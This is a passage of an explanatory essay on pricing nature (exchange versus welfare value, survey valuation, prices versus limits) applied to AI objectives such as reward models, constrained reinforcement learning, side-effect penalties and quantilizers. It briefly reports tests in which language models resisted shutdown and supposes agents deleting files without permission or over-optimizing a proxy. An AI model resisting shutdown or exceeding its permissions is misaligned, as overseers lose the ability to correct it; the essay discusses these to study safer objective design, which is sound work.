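National accountants use exchange value, the price of a good times the quantity. Welfare value is everything people gain from the good, including what they would have paid but didn't have to. Suppose a forest filters water at no cost. When people already use q million barrels a year, they would pay 10 − q dollars for one more barrel. The exchange value is q × (10 − q), and the welfare value is the area under the demand curve, 10q − q²/2.

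| Barrels of water (millions) | Price per barrel | Exchange value (millions) | Welfare value (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| 8 | $2 | $16 | $48 |
| 5 | $5 | $25 | $37.5 |
| 2 | $8 | $16 | $18 |

If the forest deteriorates and the supply falls from 8 million barrels to 5 million, the exchange value rises by $9 million while people lose $10.5 million of welfare. At 2 million barrels, the exchange value returns to its original level, although most of the benefit has gone. The World Bank's volume index avoids this problem because it tracks physical quantities.

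Exchange value is still the right choice for comparisons with GDP. GDP counts bread at its price, not at what a starving person would pay for it, so adding the welfare value of water to the exchange value of bread would exaggerate nature's share. Welfare value is the right measure for deciding whether to cut the forest down. Costanza and colleagues mixed the two in 1997. They preferred values that included what consumers gain beyond the price they pay, used other measures where they had to, and compared the total with GNP, which excludes those gains.

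UN Ecosystem Accounting uses exchange values, but most of nature's services have no market, so accountants have to imagine one. The value they get depends on the rules of that market. For example, if water from an ecosystem is free, people use 10 million barrels and its exchange value is zero. If an owner charges the most profitable price, $5 a barrel, the exchange value is $25 million.

Countries disagreed about whether the methods for estimating the monetary value of ecosystems were ready. In 2021, the UN Statistical Commission adopted the chapters on physical accounts in the UN's ecosystem accounting framework as an international standard. It recognized the chapters on monetary valuation only as principles and recommendations for countries that choose to value ecosystems, and asked for more work on the unresolved questions.

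### People who won't name a price

Some people reject putting a price on nature at all. Two goods are incommensurable if no common scale can measure both, as many people would say of friendship and money. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that moral, aesthetic, cultural and spiritual reasons are enough to justify preserving nature, without a calculated price. *Calculating Environmental Value* (1998) criticizes the $33 trillion estimate for displacing moral arguments with economic ones.

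Costanza and colleagues reply that people can't avoid valuing nature, because every decision implies a value. A government that sets safety standards for bridges has implicitly decided how much to spend to save a life. But a decision often reveals only a limit. If a town refuses $5 million for its cemetery, an observer can't tell whether the town would accept a higher offer or wouldn't sell at any price.

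Refusing to put a price on nature works well when the alternative is something people care much less about. It doesn't help when a town can afford to protect its wetland or its old forest but not both, and people consider both priceless. They then need some way to rank the two, though not necessarily in money.

Sagoff also argues that many of nature's services already have a correct market price, which is often zero because they are plentiful. This is true of one more breath of air in a clean valley, but not of the fish in the open lake described earlier.

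Surveys handle refusals badly. Someone who cares about the coast may still vote against a tax to protect it because they think the oil company should pay. Researchers sometimes drop such "protest" answers. Arrow and colleagues warned that dropping too many problematic answers could leave a sample of "quasi-experts". Dropping protest answers also removes people who object to trading money for nature at all.

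### Paying to keep it or being paid to lose it

Suppose a factory would pollute a valley. Economists could ask the residents how much they would pay to stop it, or how much they would accept to put up with it. The two answers can differ even if the residents are consistent. The table uses the standard welfare formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 1, for someone with an income of $50,000.

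| Loss of air quality | Would pay to prevent it | Would accept as compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $505 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 80% | $40,000 | $200,000 |

People can't pay more than they have to keep a good, but the compensation they might need for losing it has no such limit. For a total loss, no amount would be enough. The gap between the two amounts grows with the size of the loss, and Carson points out that it is also large when money is a poor substitute for the good. Psychologists add that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Hausman counts the gap among the survey method's chronic problems, but it isn't peculiar to surveys, since researchers find similar gaps when people trade with real money.

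Which question to ask depends on who has a right to the clean air. If the residents do, the factory should have to compensate them. By the same reasoning, compensation is the correct measure of an oil spill's harm to the public, as the NOAA panel said. The panel still recommended asking what people would pay, because people tend to exaggerate the compensation they need. This precaution was sensible, but it means a survey can follow the guidelines and still undervalue what the public lost.

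### Whose values count?

Researchers also have to decide whom to survey. After the barge Nestucca spilled oil, researchers surveyed only households in Washington State and British Columbia. The Deepwater Horizon estimate covered households across the mainland United States, but not Mexicans or Cubans who live on the same gulf, and no survey can include future generations.

Within the sample, richer people's preferences get more weight because they can pay more. In the example above, someone with an income of $100,000 would pay $20,000 to prevent the 20% loss of air quality, and someone with $10,000 would pay $2,000, even though they care equally about clean air. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's dollars, but they have to choose the weights.

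IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research for its member countries, addressed these disputes in its 2022 assessment of the values of nature, which distinguished three kinds of value. A river has instrumental value if it supplies water, intrinsic value if it matters apart from any use to people, and relational value if, for example, fishing there is part of a community's identity. Prices mostly capture instrumental value.

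IPBES identified more than 50 valuation methods, including group discussions, ecological measurements and surveys about money. Only about 2% of the studies it reviewed had consulted the people affected about the findings. More consultation would help show what a valuation has missed, but it wouldn't settle what to do when a dam gives electricity to a distant city and destroys a river that local people consider sacred.

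### Ratings used to train AI

AI developers face some of the same problems when they use people's ratings as a stand-in for what people value. When raters choose between two answers, A and B, the reward model usually gives each answer a score, r, so that

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, raters should choose A about 88% of the time. Economists fit a similar probability curve to yes-or-no votes on a tax. Because the tax varies from person to person, they can use the curve to estimate a value in dollars. A choice between two answers involves no dollar amount, so the score reflects how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much is at stake.

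This can produce something like the bird result even if every rater understands that some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to one with a harmless spelling mistake, and 95% prefer it to one that would delete a company's records. The reward model would learn the same penalty for both mistakes. Asking raters how serious each mistake is would help, but their answers might then depend on the wording of the scale, as people's payments did in the oil-spill experiment.

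The way developers collect preferences also affects the result, as Milli and colleagues found when they ranked Twitter posts by stated preferences instead of engagement. The choice of raters matters too. The roughly 40 contractors who supplied ratings for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and averaging their choices hides this disagreement.

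The NOAA panel put the burden of proof on survey designers. AI developers could similarly test their ratings by showing one group of raters an agent that deletes one file without permission and another group an agent that deletes a thousand, then checking whether the second agent gets a lower rating.

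## Can AI objectives put a price or a limit on what they leave out?

Surveys, ratings and damage models give rough values at best. Whether a rough value is good enough for an AI objective depends on how an optimizer responds to errors in it, which varies widely between cases. Instead of pricing a good, designers can set a limit on it or use methods that don't require naming it.

### When a rough price is enough

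In the content feed described earlier, an objective that counted only revenue and engagement drove diversity and well-being to zero and ended with a true value of 14.1. Suppose the designers now add the two omitted goods at a price p, so that the optimizer maximizes

revenue + engagement + p × (diversity + well-being)

The squares of the four still add up to at most 100. People value all four equally, so the correct price is 1.

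| Price p | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 19.0 |

A price that is half or twice the correct one recovers more than 80% of the value lost through the omission. The feed started at a true value of 16, and any price between 1/7 and 7 leaves people better off than they were at the start. Few surveys are wrong by a factor of seven, so on these numbers even a mediocre survey would be well worth using.

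Suppose there are two goods with x + y ≤ 10 and a true value of √x + √y. The best split is 5 and 5, worth 4.47. The optimizer instead maximizes x + p × y, where p is the weight the designers put on y. If p is below 1, swapping a unit of y for a unit of x always raises the score, so the optimizer cuts y to zero and true value ends at 3.16. A weight of 0.99 therefore gives the same result as leaving y out. A weight above 1 eliminates x instead, and at a weight of exactly 1 every split of the 10 units gets the same score, so the objective doesn't favor the best one.

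The difference comes from the shape of the frontier. In the feed, each further cut in diversity frees fewer resources than the last, so even a low price eventually stops the cutting. In the second example, the frontier is a straight line, so x and y always trade off at the same rate.

A limit does much better there. If the designers require y to be at least 5, they get the full 4.47. A limit of 2 or 8 gives 4.24, and a limit of 1 gives 4. In the feed, though, setting a limit wrong loses more than setting a price wrong. Requiring at least 2.5 each of diversity and well-being, half the right amount, gives 18.2, while half the right price gives 19.0. A requirement of twice the right amount can't be met, because no feasible state has 10 of each.

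### Prices or quantities?

A regulator who wants cleaner air can put a price on emissions by taxing them or a limit on emissions by capping them. Weitzman pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two are equivalent if the regulator knows every cost and benefit, and that setting the right price takes the same information as setting the right quantity. They differ only when the regulator is unsure. A tax then leaves the amount of clean air uncertain, because firms respond to their true costs, while a cap fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain.

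Let c be how steeply the cost of one more unit rises with quantity, b how steeply its benefit falls, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. Then, approximately,

advantage of a price over a limit = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

The sign depends only on which curve is steeper. If costs typically turn out $2 away from the estimate, σ² is 4. A price is then better than a limit by 75 cents when c = 2 and b = 0.5, but worse by $12 when c = 0.5 and b = 2. This asymmetry is typical, because as c approaches zero, a small mistake in the price produces an enormous mistake in the quantity. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

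The two examples above are close to the extremes of this formula. In the feed, people value each unit of well-being equally, but each further unit costs more revenue, which favours a price. On the straight frontier, each unit of y takes the same amount of x but adds less benefit than the last, which favours a limit. As an example of Weitzman's kind of uncertainty, suppose each unit of y really takes 1.1 units of x and the designers don't know it. A price of 1 then drives y to zero, while a limit of 5 gives a total value of 4.36, close to the best possible 4.37.

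Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, takes the title from Weitzman but studies a different kind of uncertainty. The regulator knows the average benefit to others of vaccinating one person, but not whose vaccination helps others most, and judges each policy by its worst case. A subsidy might attract mainly cautious people who rarely infect anyone, so the best policy is a quantity rule, such as a mandate, or no intervention if a mandate would cost too much. But if the regulator knows that the people who most want the vaccine are also those whose vaccination helps others most, a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit is best.

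The same reasoning suggests caution about giving an AI agent a fixed penalty for each file it deletes. The designer may know how much harm the average deletion does but not which files matter. If the files that free the most space are also the ones people most need, the penalty will fail to prevent the most harmful deletions, and a cap on deletions would be safer.

Instead of a single price or a rigid limit, designers can use a price that varies with quantity. Kang notes that other economists have argued such a schedule can beat a cap. On the straight frontier, maximizing √x + 0.5 × √y gives x = 8 and y = 2, worth 4.24, even though the weight on y is half what it should be. If the designers also charge 3 points for each unit by which y falls short of 5, the optimizer stops at y = 5, as it would for any charge above 1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a penalty of this kind for language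 models, fixed in size and applied only past a threshold. The designer has to know where the threshold belongs but not the exact penalty, which only has to be large enough.

### A price that training adjusts

Weitzman's regulator sets a price or a quantity and cannot change it for a while. He noted that his comparison would no longer matter if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. Pizer and Prest also find that outcomes can change significantly when the model includes more than one period. AI developers are closer to continual adjustment, since they can change a price thousands of times within one training run.

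Constrained reinforcement learning works this way. The designer sets a limit on some cost, and the training procedure searches for the price that enforces it. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual update, which in words is

new price = old price + step size × (measured cost − limit), but never below zero

The price rises as long as the system breaches the limit. Otherwise it falls or stays where it is.

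The town that divides 100 hectares between crops and wetland illustrates the search. Suppose nobody can put a value on flood protection, but engineers recommend at least 36 hectares of wetland. The town offers its land manager, who otherwise cares only about crops, a bonus for each hectare of wetland. The town starts the bonus at $2,000 per hectare and raises it by $10 for every hectare the wetland still falls short of 36.

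| Round | Bonus per hectare | Hectares of wetland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | 0 |
| 2 | $2,360 | 28.2 |
| 3 | $2,438 | 32.7 |
| 4 | $2,471 | 34.5 |
| Eventually | $2,500 | 36 |

The bonus settles at the shadow price of land without anyone having to estimate it. That price is right only because 36 hectares was the right limit. If the engineers had asked for 20 hectares, the bonus would still have settled, at $2,236, and nothing in the procedure would have shown that the town was underprotected.

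*Safe RLHF* (2023) used human judgments to train one model to score a language model's helpfulness and another to score its harm, then maximized the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the harm score. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the method to models that also handle images. A more recent use is closer to the problem of omission. Models that reason at length before answering are expensive to run, so developers want shorter reasoning, but an objective that counted only length would reward a model for not reasoning at all. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) minimizes length while requiring accuracy to stay within a set tolerance of a reference model's. If the reference model gets 80% right and the tolerance is two points, a drop to 75% breaches the limit by three points, and the next update increases the penalty for mistakes.

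This protects accuracy because the developers can check the answers. It doesn't protect the other benefits of long reasoning, such as letting people follow how the model reached its answer, unless someone writes a limit for them too.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, points out that with a fixed penalty, the balance between task and safety is sensitive to a hand-picked weight. With an adjustable penalty, the designer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of a weight.

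These limits usually apply to an average, which is a weakness. On the straight frontier, a full optimizer facing an adjustable price would never settle at 5 and 5. It would keep y at zero until the price passed 1, raise it straight to 10, and return it to zero when the price fell back below 1. Over time, y could average 5 and so meet the limit, even though true value stayed at 3.16 throughout. Real training moves in small steps, which makes these swings smaller. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies a version in which the final model provably converges, with a separate price for each objective that has a minimum.

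An average can also hide a few severe cases among many harmless ones. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) therefore gives each training example its own limit and penalty, which helps if the examples cover the cases that matter.

All of these methods need someone to measure the good throughout training. A learned harm score is itself a proxy, so a model can stay within a limit on that score while doing harm the score misses.

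### One price on all change

Researchers who work on side effects have tried to protect things that nobody listed. Their basic idea is to charge the agent for changing the world at all:

score = task reward − λ × (change from a baseline)

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that the baseline for measuring an agent's impact is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The first proposals penalized changes that were large or irreversible. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested comparing the likely state of the world with its likely state had the AI never existed. This definition is sensible, but the comparison is very hard to compute.

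Two later measures are easier to calculate. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes the agent for every state that it could have reached from the baseline and no longer can. In the game where an agent can push a box permanently into a corner, suppose it could reach 100 arrangements of the room by waiting but only 60 after pushing the box there, a loss of 40%. If the short route saves two points, the agent will take the longer one whenever the penalty's weight, λ, is above 5, even if its objective doesn't mention the box.

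Attainable utility preservation (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be quite arbitrary, and penalizes it for changing how well it could achieve them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains the underlying assumption that an action that greatly affects many different goals probably also affects what people care about.

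Penalizing all change seems reasonable for vases and boxes, but it also penalizes changes people want, such as a robot's delivery of medical equipment to trauma patients. A λ high enough to save every vase on the way may also prevent the delivery, and lowering it enough to allow the delivery means some vases will break. Designers therefore have to know roughly how much change the task requires.

Designers also have to decide whose options to preserve. Both measures protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes of attainable utility preservation. By this standard, nothing would be lost if an agent moved a colleague's folder to a place only the agent could open. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes the general point that an assistant can steadily reduce a bystander's influence over what happens while every state remains reachable,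 so a measure based on reachability would register no change.

Recent work keeps the idea but mostly drops the fixed price. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the system breaks the rules. Someone still has to recognize violations when they happen. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead have the agent reduce side effects as much as possible without losing more than a fixed amount of task performance. On the straight frontier, giving up 10% of x in this way raises true value from 3.16 to 4, and the designer needs no price for y. The Mother-Child paper reverses the priority, so the agent pursues its own goal only within a limit on harm to others. Which order is better depends on whether people would rather risk an unfinished task or a breached safety limit.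 For anything serious, putting the limit on harm first looks preferable.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed an idealized version of the side-effect penalty, in which the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. If the objective also values the counted attributes correctly given those fixed levels, any rise in the score is a rise in true value. This result, their Proposition 2, is nearly true by definition, and it can be of little use. The feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) with all of its resources in use, so a robot that has to hold diversity and well-being at 7 can't raise revenue and engagement together. It would do no harm, but it would leave true value at 16 when 20 was possible.

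Their other remedy is to let people intervene at regular intervals, either to replace the objective or to switch the robot off. Intervals alone don't protect against the worst case, in which the robot destroys a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one before anybody can react. The only guaranteed protection is therefore to switch it off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3).

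The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it cuts an omitted attribute only to raise a counted one. The designer then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity (the true value gained per unit of resources). If the objective counts the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient rise in the score also raises true value, for small enough changes (Theorem 3). A designer who keeps updating the list of counted attributes is guaranteed an improvement at each step, as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the time between updates and the sensitivity ranking has no tie at the cut-off (Proposition 4).

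In the feed, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designers' incomplete objective was right at first. It became wrong when all four attributes reached 5, where their sensitivities are equal, and the problem was that nobody replaced it then.

Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. The objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, the robot holds the rest constant, and the designer picks a new pair whenever their ranking by sensitivity changes.

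| Attributes the objective counts | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Two objectives, each omitting half of what people value, reach the best possible state. In general, the process converges to that state if the constraint and people's values are both suitably curved and the earlier compactness condition holds.

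Neth objects that the method assumes away the reason for using a proxy. Every attribute may have to enter the objective at some point, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Working out sensitivities also requires measuring true value, and a robot can't hold an attribute constant if nobody can tell its level.

This is a strong objection to the method as a general solution. It is weaker where measurement is possible but expensive. A company might be able to survey community well-being twice a year, which is far too seldom to train on but often enough to tell whether the ranking has changed. Under Proposition 4, the system then has to change things slowly enough that waiting six months between surveys doesn't matter.

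### Stopping when things get worse

Neth prefers a less ambitious strategy called chill optimization. The designer optimizes the best available proxy, stops if true value starts to fall, and tries to build a better proxy before starting again. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling. The strategy won't necessarily find the best state, and true value may fall from the first step, but stopping limits the damage.

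How much true value is lost depends largely on how soon the designer notices the decline. In the feed example, true value peaks at 20. A designer who noticed the decline when the score was 12 would stop at a true value of 19.5, while one who noticed at a score of 14 would stop at 16, after the whole gain had been lost.

Neth also points out that true value can fall because of a natural disaster or someone else's bad behaviour, in which case stopping the optimizer may make matters worse. It can also stay steady for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. Neth's other concern is that the AI system must let people switch it off. Some tests have found language models resisting shutdown, though it's unclear how much of that was role-play. Neth still thinks it should be easier to build a system that accepts being switched off than one with the optimal proxy for every state, and that seems right.

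Developers can build the stopping point into training if they can find it once. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method for this from Moskovitz and colleagues (2023). Researchers first train a model to maximize the reward while a better judge scores its answers, and note the reward at which those scores start to fall. They then train the real model to reach that reward and go no further, using multipliers that can turn negative and push the reward back down. The method needs that better judge, which can be a larger model in a laboratory but may not exist for the goods an objective leaves out.

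### Choosing from the top instead of the very top

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimization without waiting for signs of trouble. It picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary actions, such as the best 10%, instead of taking the action with the highest score. Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because their results show how badly things can go when a system fully optimizes a slightly wrong objective.

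Suppose an agent has 10,000 plans to choose from and 10 of them would be disastrous, but the objective ranks those 10 highest. A maximizer is certain to choose a disastrous plan. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% chooses among 1,000 plans, so its risk of disaster is 1%. Narrowing the choice to the top 1% raises the risk to 10%. In general, picking at random from the top 10% makes any outcome at most ten times as likely as it would be if the agent picked at random from all the plans.

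So the method protects goods that nobody listed, provided ordinary behaviour already respects them. A designer has to know whether it does, and it won't always. At the railway junction with four settings, one of which causes a crash, choosing at random from the top half of the agent's ranking still causes a crash half the time. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1% chance of disaster, an agent that makes 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one. A quantilizer is therefore more attractive for a few important choices than for an agent that acts all day.

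### Enough of several things

O'Neill and colleagues want AI to satisfice, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to an extreme. As in strong sustainability, doing well on one objective can't make up for missing the threshold on another.

For the thresholds, O'Neill and colleagues propose Kate Raworth's Doughnut. Its inner ring is a social foundation of needs such as health, education and energy, and its outer ring is an ecological ceiling of limits on things like climate change and water use. The aim is to get everyone above the foundation without breaching the ceiling. The researchers think it's harder to imagine a disaster from an AI with this task than from one told to maximize GDP.

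They are probably right about the comparison, because the Doughnut lists much more of what people value and gives no credit for endless increases. But a threshold has to be about right. In the feed, a minimum of 4 for each attribute permits many states, some worth no more than the starting 16, while a minimum of 5 permits only the best state and no state satisfies a minimum of 5.1. A good without a threshold gets no direct protection, though an agent that stops once it meets its thresholds has less reason to use that good up. An agent that tries to be as certain as possible that it has met every threshold is maximizing again, because it can always seek more certainty.

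The thresholds are also hard to use while so many are unmet. By O'Neill and colleagues' count, humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. An AI system asked to fix both would have to decide which shortfall to reduce first and how much of one to accept in order to reduce another. Until every threshold is met, it would need weights to make that decision, and those weights are in effect prices.

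Proposals for limiting AI's own use of resources include caps on data-centre energy or computing power, alongside taxes on environmental damage. A cap keeps total use below the limit, even when greater efficiency would otherwise lead companies to use more. Weitzman's analysis supports a cap where damage rises steeply near a boundary. It also gives a reason to prefer a tax when many companies have different and unrelated costs, because under a tax the companies that can save energy most cheaply will save the most.
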